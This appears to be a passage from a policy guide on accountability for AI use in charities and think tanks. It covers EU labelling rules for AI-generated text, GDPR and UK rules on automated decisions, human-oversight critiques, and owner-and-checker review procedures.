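Organisations can demonstrate that they comply by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, published on 10 June 2026. It has separate sections for companies that provide AI systems and for organisations that use them. The European Commission states on its official page for the code that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider the code adequate for demonstrating compliance.

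Commitment 4 of the section for users concerns human review. Media organisations already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must have a policy, proportionate to their size and resources, that includes at least the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility and an overview of the measures and staff that ensure adequate review before publication. Signatories must also publish contact details if these are not already public.

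Signatories do not have to document individual reviews. A ten-person charity could satisfy Commitment 4 with a page that names its research director and explains that a housing specialist checks the facts in every report before release. Bontcheva and colleagues let signatories choose whether to record more about the nature of a review or what AI contributed.

The Act exempts a text from labelling only if someone has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The code defines the texts that need a label as those that nobody has reviewed and for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Read literally, this would also exempt an unreviewed text as long as someone was legally responsible for it. But the code does not replace the Act, so an organisation that names a responsible person but skips the review still has to label the text.

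If an organisation signs the code, authorities will focus on whether it follows the code, and may treat doing so as a reason to reduce a fine. The European Commission expects organisations that do not sign to explain how their own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. A charity that does not sign therefore has more reason to keep records of its reviews.

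The European Commission (2026) lists 219 organisations that had signed the section for users by 18 November 2026. They include Lufthansa, the European Court of Auditors, several newspapers and a few non-profit associations. The list does not include Bruegel or the Centre for European Policy Studies, two well-known Brussels think tanks, or Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC or Accenture. The code is voluntary, so their absence does not suggest that they break the law.

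### Organisations outside the EU, fines and enforcement

An organisation outside the EU has to comply if it foresees that people in the EU will receive and use the text, for instance because it directs or authorises distribution there. It does not have to comply if the text reaches them through channels it could not foresee or control. A London think tank that launches an AI-drafted report in Brussels is clearly covered.

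The British housing charity's position is less certain. The European Commission counts posting a deepfake on the open internet as foreseeable distribution in the EU, but gives no such example for text. If the same reasoning applies to text, almost any public website is covered. The charity could reply that it had no reason to expect EU readers for a report on evictions in one English borough. That argument would be weaker if the charity had emailed the report to housing groups in Dublin.

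The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a business, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is the lower of the two amounts, so a small consultancy with a turnover of €600,000 could be fined at most €18,000. The guidelines do not specify whether a charity of the same size gets the lower cap. EU law generally treats an organisation as an enterprise if it carries out economic activity, whatever its legal form, so a charity that sells training or research has a better claim to the lower cap than one that relies on donations. Fines have to be proportionate, and authorities should consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate or negligent.

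National market surveillance authorities enforce the rule against most organisations. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. Authorities in different countries may at first disagree about how much fact-checking is enough. The Court of Justice could settle the matter, but it usually takes more than a year to answer a question from a national court.

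### Whether the exception encourages real review

The best argument for the exception is that review can do more for readers than a label can, because a reviewer can remove a false figure that a label would leave in place. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that the label is meant to inform people about a text's origin, not its trustworthiness. Readers also rate headlines labelled as AI-generated as slightly less accurate even when they are true, which gives publishers a reason to avoid the label by paying for a competent reviewer.

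However, the same drawback gives an organisation a reason to claim a review that never took place. A reader can't tell whether an expert checked an unlabelled report for 15 hours, a manager approved it in two minutes, or people wrote it without AI. An authority can ask for more information than a reader can, but a signatory to the code may have only a general policy to show.

Such a policy still has some use as evidence. Suppose a think tank publishes 40 AI-drafted reports a year, each with 60 references, and its policy gives one person a day a week to review them. Comparing the references with the text would take about 600 hours a year, and the reviewer has roughly 350. The authority could conclude that the think tank does not have the staff to carry out the review it claims. Two such reviewers would have enough time, but the authority could not tell from the policy whether they had skipped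 a particular report.

The published text also provides some evidence of whether anyone reviewed it. A report full of invented references was probably not fact-checked, and academics and journalists who find such references can now complain to an authority. But competent reviewers also miss errors, so a few false references do not prove that nobody reviewed the report.

A good reason not to require a file on every review is that a government authority able to demand a newspaper's editing notes might discover its sources or put pressure on its editors. A human rights group investigating the police faces the same danger. The code therefore protects editorial independence and journalists' sources. This reason applies much less to a consultancy's report on loyalty schemes. Even a human rights group could usually record the reviewer's name, the date and the version checked without exposing a source.

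The exception will probably help most in organisations that already intend to review their work, because it gives a checker a legal reason to insist on seeing the final version. It does much less to deter an organisation that is willing to lie. An honest charity should keep a short record of who checked each document, even though the code does not require one. If an authority asks about a report a year later, a policy that describes what usually happens will not show who checked it.

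## Decisions about people, money and priorities

A checker can compare a report with its sources before publication. With decisions, an AI tool may have had its main effect before anyone starts to review its output. It can contribute in four ways:

- Informing: the tool gives people material about an option, such as a summary of a grant application.
- Recommending: the tool suggests an outcome, for instance with a score or the word "fund".
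- Filtering: the tool determines which options people look at.
- Deciding: the tool's output takes effect without anyone considering the case.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) similarly separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. It leaves out filtering, which is easy to mistake for recommendation.

When an AI tool filters options, people decide only about those it lets through, because the tool has already decided about the rest. One way to tell whether a person's signature involved a decision is to ask whether she saw anything that could have led her to a different outcome. A director who signs 160 rejection letters to applicants whose applications only the tool has read is carrying out the tool's decisions. An AI summary can have a similar effect if it leaves out the one fact that would have won the applicant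 a grant.

### The charity's 200 applications

Suppose the housing charity has money for 20 grants. Its AI tool ranks the 200 applications, and a panel reads the top 40. At ten minutes per application, the panel reads for less than seven hours, instead of the more than 33 it would need to read all 200.

Suppose also that a panel that read all 200 applications would have funded three of the 160 that the tool rejected. The actual panel funds the other 17 that the full reading would have selected, and gives the last three grants to the next best applicants among the 40. All 20 recipients look deserving, and the panel has no reason to suspect that it missed anyone. The three applicants who lost out know only that they were among the 180 who didn't get a grant.

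The tool was right about 157 of its 160 rejections, or 98 per cent, and its supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. But the other three rejections removed 15 per cent of the 20 applicants who should have received a grant.

Reading a random sample of the rejected applications is of limited help. If the panel reads 32 of the 160, which takes over five hours, it has a 51 per cent chance of missing all three (128/160 × 127/159 × 126/158). For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, it would have to read 101, and reading the remaining 59 would take less than ten more hours.

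Sampling is better at revealing a persistent fault. If the tool loses three good applications every year, five annual samples of 32 are 97 per cent likely to include at least one of them. Finding one might persuade the charity to replace the tool, but the change would come too late for most of the people the tool had rejected.

### Other ways to use AI on the applications

The charity could have the AI tool rank all 200 applications without excluding any, and the panel could then read them all, starting at the top. This removes the filter only if the panel reads number 190 as carefully as number 10. That is unlikely, because by then the panel will have been reading for more than 30 hours and will know that the tool rated the application as weak. Shuffling the applications and hiding their ranks would help, but the panel could then make little use of the ranking until it had finished reading.

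In a second design, people score every application before they see the AI tool's scores, and then reread the applications where the two sets of scores differ most. This may catch an application that a tired reader misjudged. The design saves no time, and rereading 30 applications would add five hours.

A third design limits the tool to checking eligibility. The charity sets rules, such as that applicants must live in the borough and may ask for no more than £2,000, and the tool flags applications that seem to break them. If it flags 50, a member of staff can check each in about two minutes by looking at the address or the amount. The panel reads the other 150. Staff can see from the form if the tool has wrongly flagged someone, and the panel will probably notice if it has let an ineligible applicant through.

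The charity could also do without AI by first asking each applicant for a single page. Reading 200 pages at three minutes each would take ten hours, and reading 40 full applications would take another seven.

| Design | Reading time | Applications rejected unread |
|---|---|---|
| AI shortlists 40 | 7 hours | 160 |
| AI shortlists 40, and the panel reads 32 others at random | 12 hours | 128 |
| One-page first stage without AI | 17 hours | None, though 160 on one page only |
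| AI checks eligibility and staff confirm | 27 hours | None that meet the rules |
| AI ranks and the panel reads all | 33 hours | None, if the panel reads to the end |
| People score first, then compare with AI | 38 hours | None |

The eligibility check is probably the best use of AI here, because its errors are the easiest to see. If the charity cannot spare 27 hours, the one-page form is a better way to save time than the filter, and it also saves the applicants work. No experiment has compared these designs on real grant applications, so the hours each design takes are more certain than the quality of the decisions it produces.

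### GDPR Article 22 and the rulings on scores

EU law on automated decisions comes mainly from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the loss of a benefit or the refusal of credit (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

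Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a person formally approve each decision. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review". In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sells applicant scores to grant-makers could be making automated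 decisions if their panels draw strongly on the scores, even though the panels formally approve each decision.

In February 2025 the court also ruled that people can require an organisation to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that the organisation cannot refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. A charity that asks a chatbot for a score out of 100 would struggle to give such an explanation.

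Authorities enforce Article 22. The Dutch regulator has fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

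An EU charity that let an AI tool reject 160 people's applications for emergency housing grants would probably breach Article 22 of the GDPR. It could hardly claim that automation was necessary for a contract, since people could read the applications. Consent would also be doubtful if applicants had to agree in order to be considered. The law may change, because EU governments want to amend the GDPR, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can't start until the Parliament has agreed its own position.

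### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK has had a more permissive rule since 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a framework based on safeguards. A comparison of the two systems by the law firm Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), explains that British organisations, unlike EU ones, can rely on their "legitimate interests" for such decisions. British organisations must still inform people about the decisions and let them contest the result and obtain a human review.

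A decision is solely automated under the new rule if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains this phrase in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A human reviewer should assess each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. She should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The organisation should record how she was involved.

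This list covers much of the knowledge, competence and power that accountability requires. It leaves out time, but a reviewer with 72 seconds for each application could hardly meet its requirements.

The ICO says spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. The charity's check of 32 rejections may reveal a bad filter, but the other 128 are still solely automated.

The ICO found the same problem in recruitment. Most employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that many decisions were solely automated in practice. *Meaningful human involvement* gives a case study in which a tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated,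 even though the manager clicked the button and could have read the answers. A single recruitment round can therefore include both solely automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human involvement.

Automating the eligibility check is easier to justify. The ICO distinguishes a system that evaluates a person from one that applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A £2,000 limit is a simple rule, but judging from a letter whether someone is "at serious risk of homelessness" requires an evaluation, so a person should do it.

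The rules apply only to significant decisions. The ICO's factors include a person's finances and access to housing, so a grant that prevents an eviction almost certainly qualifies, while a free conference ticket probably does not. The permissive rule also does not cover decisions based even partly on sensitive data. For those, the charity would need either the applicant's explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest. Many people who apply for help with housing mention an illness or disability, so this restriction could rule out the AI filter for many applications.

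The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final guidance as forthcoming. But the requirement for meaningful involvement is already law, and the ICO says its older guidance set the same standard.

### The AI Act's high-risk duties

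Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

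Organisations that use such a system must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also tell people when they use the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

Recruitment, which includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, is the high-risk use that a think tank or charity is most likely to encounter. An organisation that uses a general chatbot for this may also take on the developer's duties, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. The duties for recruitment and similar uses do not apply until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed them in changes to the Act. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* notes that the EU adopted these changes on 29 June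 2026.

The high-risk list includes deciding who is eligible for essential public assistance, if a public authority or someone acting on its behalf makes the decision. A charity in Dublin that distributed a council's emergency fund could therefore have the duties that apply to high-risk uses. Grants that a charity makes from its own donors' money are not on the list.

| Decision in which AI rejects cases nobody reads | GDPR Article 22 (EU) | UK rule | AI Act high-risk duties (EU, from December 2027) |
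|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency grants to individuals | Prohibited without an exception | Allowed with safeguards, restricted for sensitive data | Usually none, unless on behalf of a public authority |
| Job applications | Prohibited without an exception | Allowed with safeguards, restricted for sensitive data | Apply |
| Grants to organisations | Generally does not apply | Generally does not apply | Generally do not apply |
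| A campaign or research priority | Does not apply | Does not apply | Do not apply |

Discrimination law still applies to recruitment, whether a person or an AI tool rejects the candidate.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

These laws all assume that a suitable person can protect people from a bad automated decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, disputes this. He surveyed 41 policies, of which 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. His argument runs roughly as follows:

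1. Government algorithms can be inaccurate or biased, and they cannot adapt to unusual circumstances.
2. Policies allow governments to use them anyway, provided that a person oversees the decisions.
3. People cannot reliably provide that oversight.
4. The requirement therefore makes flawed algorithms look safe without preventing the harm they do.
5. It also shifts the blame from the leaders and suppliers responsible for an algorithm to the staff who operate it.
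6. Policymakers should therefore stop relying on such oversight to protect people.

The third premise is the crucial one. Besides the research on automation bias, Green cites police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk-assessment tools, but typically for the worse, for instance by detaining people the tool recommended releasing. Green also finds it ironic that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

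For the fourth premise, Green discusses a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that is not allowed to change any has no use. The same objection applies to a grants panel that consults an AI ranking but promises not to let it affect the result.

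Green's example for the fifth is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but they also served as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure.

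The evidence for the third premise is strong if "reliably" means that people catch most errors, but it does not show that they add nothing. Green cites an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the errors made by a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved on AI's results in tasks they were better at than the AI. Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge cannot look up. A grants officer can check a summary against the application. The premise therefore applies better to an AI tool that predicts which tenants will lose their homes than to one that extracts the amount of rent they owe from documents.

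The fourth and fifth premises rest on examples. Nobody has compared similar agencies with and without an oversight rule to see whether the rule makes them adopt worse tools.

### Green's remedy and the replies to it

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages, rather than leaving decisions to algorithms alone. First, an agency must explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If it cannot, it should not use the algorithm. Second, the agency must publish this justification, and it may proceed only after public review and approval.

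He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. His remedy is itself human oversight in the broader sense of arrangements that let people check or stop AI, so the dispute is about where in the process people should intervene.

Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can fail easily and may sometimes be impossible. They propose adding layers, in which one person corrects individual outputs, others watch the pattern over weeks and can redesign the system, and a third group enforces the rules. This is a good reply for the charity, since someone who samples rejections over several years will probably find the three applications it lost, which a reader of individual applications will never see. But it concedes much of Green's point, because the protection then comes largely from the institution.

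Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching the form of oversight to the risk, with a person involved in each decision where an error could do serious harm and only periodic monitoring where the risk is low. This is a sensible way to allocate staff time, but it does not address Green's doubt that the person involved in high-risk decisions can provide the oversight needed.

Written justifications can also become a formality. Data protection law already requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data in advance. Yet many employers in the ICO's recruitment study had not completed an assessment or had produced one without adequate measures against the risks, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision*. Green's second stage is meant to prevent this by letting outsiders reject a weak justification, but a small charity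 has no electorate to consult.

The charity can still apply a modest version of his test. Before using the filter, it runs it on last year's 200 applications, which the panel read in full, and counts how many of the 20 successful ones the filter would have rejected. If the filter rejects three, the charity has found the problem before anyone lost a grant. If it rejects none, it could still reject up to about 14 per cent of good applications in future. The test also treats the panel's old choices as correct, so a filter that copies the panel's prejudices would pass. The charity could then show the results to its trustees and a few former applicants, including some it had turned down, and let them veto the filter.

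### Choosing a campaign or a research priority

Neither the GDPR nor the UK test applies when a think tank chooses next year's research topic, because the decision is not about a particular person. Trustees still have a general duty to act in their charity's interests, but no rule requires meaningful human involvement in the choice. Such a decision can have larger consequences than a grant, because a campaign may take up half the staff for a year.

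Filtering is also harder to detect here, because there is no rejected applicant to complain when an AI tool leaves an idea off the shortlist. The organisation cannot test the tool on many past cases either, as it makes perhaps one such choice a year and never learns how the alternatives would have turned out.

A ranking of priorities also depends on values that it may not reveal. Suppose an AI tool scores two possible campaigns out of ten:

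| Campaign | People affected | Chance of success | Average with equal weights | Average with 60% weight on people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp homes | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Legal advice for tenants | 5 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

Legal advice ranks first if the two criteria count equally, but damp homes ranks first if the number of people affected counts for 60 per cent. Because the weights determine the result here, a director who approves the ranking without having set them has left the main decision to the tool. She should set them before she sees any scores, or she may adjust them until her favourite ranks first.

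Even then, the scores may draw attention away from what the tool did not measure. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and other people gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. A charity that sees figures for reach and chance of success may similarly forget to ask whether it knows anything about damp, or whether another group is already running the campaign.

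The simplest protection is to discuss every idea without filtering. A charity rarely has more than about 30 serious ideas, and discussing each for five minutes takes two and a half hours. AI can help by suggesting more ideas or finding out who else works on each one. If the charity asks its members for ideas and gets 500, AI can group the duplicates, and someone can read each group to check for unusual suggestions wrongly grouped with common ones.

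## A named person at each step of the work

Checking references, questioning a chatbot's framing and reading applications all take hours that busy staff would rather spend on other work. These tasks are more likely to get done if one named person, the owner, has to do them and another, the checker, has to confirm that they were done. The owner answers for the use of AI in a piece of work, and the checker examines that work and can send it back.

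### AlgorithmWatch's seven steps

Helming and Marsh base a procedure on these two roles in the guidelines AlgorithmWatch published on 5 August 2026. They wrote it for politicians, officials and their advisers, but a think tank or charity could follow it with few changes.

1. Decide whether the use is in scope. It is if the chatbot's output could affect the goal, whose interests count most, the account of causes, the options, or the case for a recommendation. A use that leaves staff unsure is probably in scope.
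2. Name an owner and a checker. The owner must be someone who does the work with the chatbot. The checker can be a more senior colleague or someone with particular skill in holding AI use to account.
3. Make both aware of the risks. The organisation provides short guidance, examples and quick training, so that the procedure does not depend on a few skilled people.
4. Challenge the output. The owner varies the prompts, perhaps with help from colleagues of different backgrounds, and uses experts, databases and ordinary searches to find what the chatbot left out.
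5. Keep a short record. It answers three questions: what the chatbot contributed and where it influenced the work, what the owner accepted and what she treated with scepticism, and how she explored other ways of framing the issue.
6. Have the record checked. The checker reads it alongside the output and looks for signs that the challenges had a real effect. If she is not satisfied, the owner repeats steps 4 and 5.
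7. Review samples periodically. The team reads several outputs with their records and notes which problems recur.

Staff go through the first six steps once for each brief or report, not for each prompt. The seventh step can reveal things that no single checker would see. In the guidelines' invented transport department, staff review six briefs and find that chatbots usually start with congestion pricing and mention retailers and disability groups only when someone asks about them. They then add a list of affected groups to their guidance. Helming and Marsh report no trial of the steps.

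The first step is risky for a research organisation. Helming and Marsh give extracting data from documents into a table as an example of a use that is probably out of scope, although they want staff to verify the data. In the housing charity's report, this extraction could record eviction notices as evictions, which would change the argument of the whole report. The charity should therefore give factual checks an owner and a checker too, whatever it decides at step 1.

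Step 6 also has a gap, because the checker mainly examines a record that the owner wrote. To prevent rubber-stamping, Helming and Marsh want the checker, before approving anything, to see in this record which prompts the owner used, what she checked and what she changed. But a checker who reads that someone verified all 60 references has to open a few of them to find out whether that is true.

### What other organisations require

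Many organisations have no rules on AI use. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Grassroots and non-profit perspectives on generative AI* reports that 73 per cent of the organisations in its research had no AI policy or guidelines, and that two thirds of those that did had incomes above £1 million. Oh (2026) writes in *S.Korea* that almost no civil society organisation in South Korea has an AI policy, although activists use AI at work on their own judgement.

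Tony Bader's proposal for On Think Tanks is meant to fill this gap. He recommends an internal "AI constitution" of three to five pages that settles which tools staff may use, which data they may never upload, when they must disclose AI use, who is accountable when something goes wrong, and how AI can support critical thinking without replacing it.

Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala propose a more detailed, nine-point policy for ACCORD, a unit of the Austrian Red Cross that researches conditions in asylum seekers' countries of origin. Officials and judges rely on such research when they decide asylum claims. The three wrote *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research, information management, and knowledge processing?* as master's students at the London School of Economics, and their proposal does not represent ACCORD's views.

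The table compares these two proposals with four policies in force: the *AI Policy for Stimson Publications* (2025) of the Stimson Center, an American think tank; RUSI's internal rules (2026); the *Internal AI Governance Policy and Framework* (2026) of HURIDOCS, which helps others document human rights abuses; and the March 2026 policy of the Institute for Government, a British think tank.

| Rules | Require | Forbid | Leave vague |
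|---|---|---|---|
| On Think Tanks (proposal) | A person compares every AI-generated claim and citation with the primary source | Uploading personal data, donor agreements or unpublished data to external tools | When to disclose AI use, which each organisation decides |
| Edwards and colleagues (proposal for ACCORD) | Staff verify all output and record the tool, its purpose and the stage of work | Entering confidential data into public tools; using AI to create new content | What counts as new content |
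| Stimson Center | Authors plan their AI use, then tell editors what they used and how they reviewed it | Invented or altered citations; undisclosed use | When readers must be told about AI-assisted text |
| RUSI | Staff tell a manager which tools they use and add a note to any research output that AI assisted | Entering sensitive data; presenting AI text as one's own | Who checks the facts |
| HURIDOCS | Staff review and disclose AI content before sharing it outside | Final decisions about people by AI; using partners' data without approval | What a reviewer has to check |
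| Institute for Government | Authors disclose any approved exception | AI drafting of main text or press releases; AI sifting of job applications | How staff check endnotes that AI produced |

None of the six requires a named second person to examine the use of AI in every document. Stimson comes closest, because its authors must report to reviewers and editors. DemocracyNext's *AI Policy* (2026), from a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, requires a team member to review, verify and "own" every output before use. But it does not require a record of that person's name, so nobody could identify them a year later.

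The last column has some serious gaps. The Institute for Government bans AI from its main text but allows it to produce endnotes, which is where invented references usually appear. Deloitte used AI for much the same purpose in its report for the Australian government. The Institute holds contributors accountable for accuracy, so presumably somebody checks the notes, but the ban itself doesn't protect against invented references.

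The proposal for ACCORD forbids AI to create new content but also explains how to check "drafted text". ACCORD already uses a version of ChatGPT to draft summaries for its public database, and staff have caught invented details in some of them. Staff would therefore first need to know whether a summary counts as new content.

In its standard note, RUSI tells readers which parts of the research AI assisted, warns that the information may contain errors, and disclaims "any responsibility or liability" for how people use or interpret it. The warning is honest, but a think tank has to answer for findings it wants ministers to use, and the disclaimer is hard to reconcile with a policy that requires staff to check all AI output.

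These differences also make a missing AI note hard to interpret. At the Institute for Government, a missing note should mean that AI did not draft the main text. At the Public Policy Institute of California, AI may have drafted some of it, because PPIC (2026) does not require staff to tell readers about AI use in content that goes through normal human review. The World Conference on Research Integrity (2026) is consulting on a global standard for disclosing AI use in research articles. If publishers adopt the standard, think tanks could borrow its format.

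AlgorithmWatch's generative AI policy for its own staff is looser than the guidelines it published for governments. AlgorithmWatch asks staff to involve a colleague in their checks "where practical" and relies on individual judgement. It admits that this works only if staff already care about the risks, and advises other organisations to consider stricter rules if their staff do not.

### The charity's report from start to finish

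Suppose Ruth Doyle, the housing charity's research officer, owns its report. Martin Pickering, who runs the charity's advice service and knows housing law, checks it. Colleagues can own individual steps, but Doyle answers for how AI was used in the report as a whole.

| Step | AI may | Owner of the step | What they must check | What they record | What stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Framing | Suggest missing groups and options | Doyle | The chatbot's list against one she wrote first | Both lists, with additions marked | She cannot give her own reason for the question |
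| 2. Searching | Find studies and documents | Doyle | That each source exists; a second search without the tool | Tools, search terms and dates | A study that Pickering knows is missing |
| 3. Extracting | Copy figures from documents she supplies | Doyle | The row, unit, year and definition of each figure | A page number for each figure | A figure that she cannot find in the source |
| 4. Analysing | Write code and group findings | Doyle | The main results, by a second calculation | The code and the version of the data | Two calculations that disagree |
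| 5. Drafting | Draft from her notes | Doyle | All 60 references against the text | Which chapters AI drafted | A factual claim without a source |
| 6. Checking | Flag possible errors | Pickering | 12 random references, every headline figure, all definitions | What he opened and what he sent back | One bad reference, until he has checked all 60 |
| 7. Deciding | Argue against each recommendation | The director | Whether the evidence supports it and who would lose | Reasons for accepting and rejecting options | A recommendation that she cannot defend without the chatbot |
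| 8. Publishing | Translate and shorten | The communications officer | Each version against the approved text | Who approved which version, and when | An AI edit that Pickering has not seen |

At step 3, Doyle gives the tool documents she has already collected. In their *Assessment of Needs and Requirements* (2026), ACCORD and the Austrian asylum office's research unit, Staatendokumentation, recommend human verification "adequate to the risk involved". They expect AI's work on documents supplied by staff to be easier to check than information AI has found itself, because staff can compare the result with the documents. They also note that an AI search may find information that would otherwise be missed, which is why the charity still uses one at step 2.

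The last column is useful only if the director respects it. If she wants to publish anyway, she should have to write her reason in the record and sign it. A director who would override Pickering in conversation may be less willing to do so in writing.

A complete record for the report might read:

> Ruth Doyle owned the evictions report, and Martin Pickering checked it. A chatbot suggested 14 studies, extracted the council figures and drafted chapter 2. We kept nine of the studies and rejected the chatbot's claim that closing the advice centre caused the rise. It proposed emergency loans, and we added legal aid, which was on our own list and which two tenants also suggested. Doyle compared all 60 references with the text. Pickering rechecked 12 of them, found that eviction notices had been counted as evictions, and then rechecked the other 48. Doyle corrected two figures, and Pickering approved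 version 8 on 14 May.

This answers Helming and Marsh's three questions and takes perhaps 20 minutes to write. The checks behind it take much longer. Doyle spent 15 hours on the references, and Pickering spent three on his sample and another 12 on the error he found. The record is also more convincing because it includes a mistake. The next reader should be suspicious of a record in which the owner accepted everything and the checker changed nothing.

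### When the director is both owner and checker

In a ten-person charity, the director may write a report herself, and everyone who could check it works for her. Rereading it herself the next morning is not a second check, because she will make the same assumptions.

She could let Pickering check it and promise in writing, before he starts, that the report will not go out until he approves it. This gives him the power to reject it, which is one condition of real accountability, but he may still hesitate to embarrass the person who sets his salary. A trustee or a researcher at another charity has less to lose. Two small charities could check each other's reports if each keeps the other's draft confidential. Checking 12 references would take about three hours.

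AlgorithmWatch accepts something simpler when resources are short, such as explaining your checks to a colleague. This takes ten minutes and may expose a check that the director forgot, but the colleague will not discover that a source contradicts the text. If nobody else can look at the sources, the record should state that the report had no second check. Entering the director's name twice would be misleading. She should also leave out any accusation against a named landlord until someone else has verified it.

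### Deadlines

Helming and Marsh want each task's plan to include time for checks, even when staff are under pressure. This helps with known deadlines, but some problems come up on the last day.

*AI Policy at We Move Europe* describes how the campaign group WeMove Europe replaced references for a campaign on PFAS, a class of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Several references disappeared from the web on the day the group finalised the text, shortly before the launch. Staff used ChatGPT to find alternatives, and two members of the campaigns team reviewed and verified them.

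Having two people check a handful of sources is a sensible emergency procedure. But a tool searching for a source to fit a finished sentence will tend to find one that agrees with it, and the publisher may have withdrawn the original page because it was wrong. The two reviewers should therefore also ask why the page disappeared and search for evidence against the sentence.

When there is too much to check, the charity should publish fewer claims rather than skip the check. With four hours left and 15 minutes for each reference, one person can compare 16 references with the text and two people can compare 32. The charity could release a short summary based on those references and publish the full report a week later.

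When nobody can verify each item separately, as with a large collection of data from the web, PPIC's rule requires staff to use a method that keeps errors to a minimum and to describe it in the publication. This is reasonable for 10,000 web pages, but a charity would be abusing the rule if it used it to avoid checking 60 references individually because the launch was the next day.

### Staff who hide their AI use

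A record is no use if a colleague has used AI without telling the owner. This is common where staff adopt AI faster than managers write rules. Edwards and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy in which about 70 per cent of humanitarian workers reported using AI every week, while fewer than a quarter of organisations had a formal policy.

Some organisations threaten penalties. Stimson may reject work it believes contains undisclosed AI use, and it bars authors from writing for it after repeated concerns, a rule it calls "two strikes". RUSI requires staff to report any breach of its policy immediately, including their own, and warns that a breach may lead to disciplinary action. The threat of discipline gives researchers a good reason not to report themselves if they have pasted in an AI paragraph without checking it.

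Penalties also require proof. Stimson acknowledges that detection software can only estimate the probability that AI wrote a text, and says it may ask authors for their drafts and notes. This is fairer than relying on a detector's score, because an honest author can usually provide them. Drafts and notes are less useful for checking whether a chatbot chose what the author read, since that leaves no trace in the prose.

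Edwards and colleagues instead recommend that staff be able to report AI errors and misuse without fear of blame. In *Slowing down without standing still*, Olgado describes how HURIDOCS used surveys and informal conversations to find out what its staff were already doing before it set rules, and a wish to let people "even mess up safely". Bader reports from his advisory work that most staff welcome clear rules and are not trying to cut corners. Neither he nor Olgado measured whether people became more open as a result.

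The two approaches can work together if the charity disciplines people for lying about their AI use but not for making mistakes. Everyone who hands over a chapter states in writing which AI tools they used and for what, and "none" is an acceptable answer. Someone who admits to an unchecked paragraph gets help checking it. South Africa's communications minister could have asked his officials for the same statement.

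### Confidential testimony

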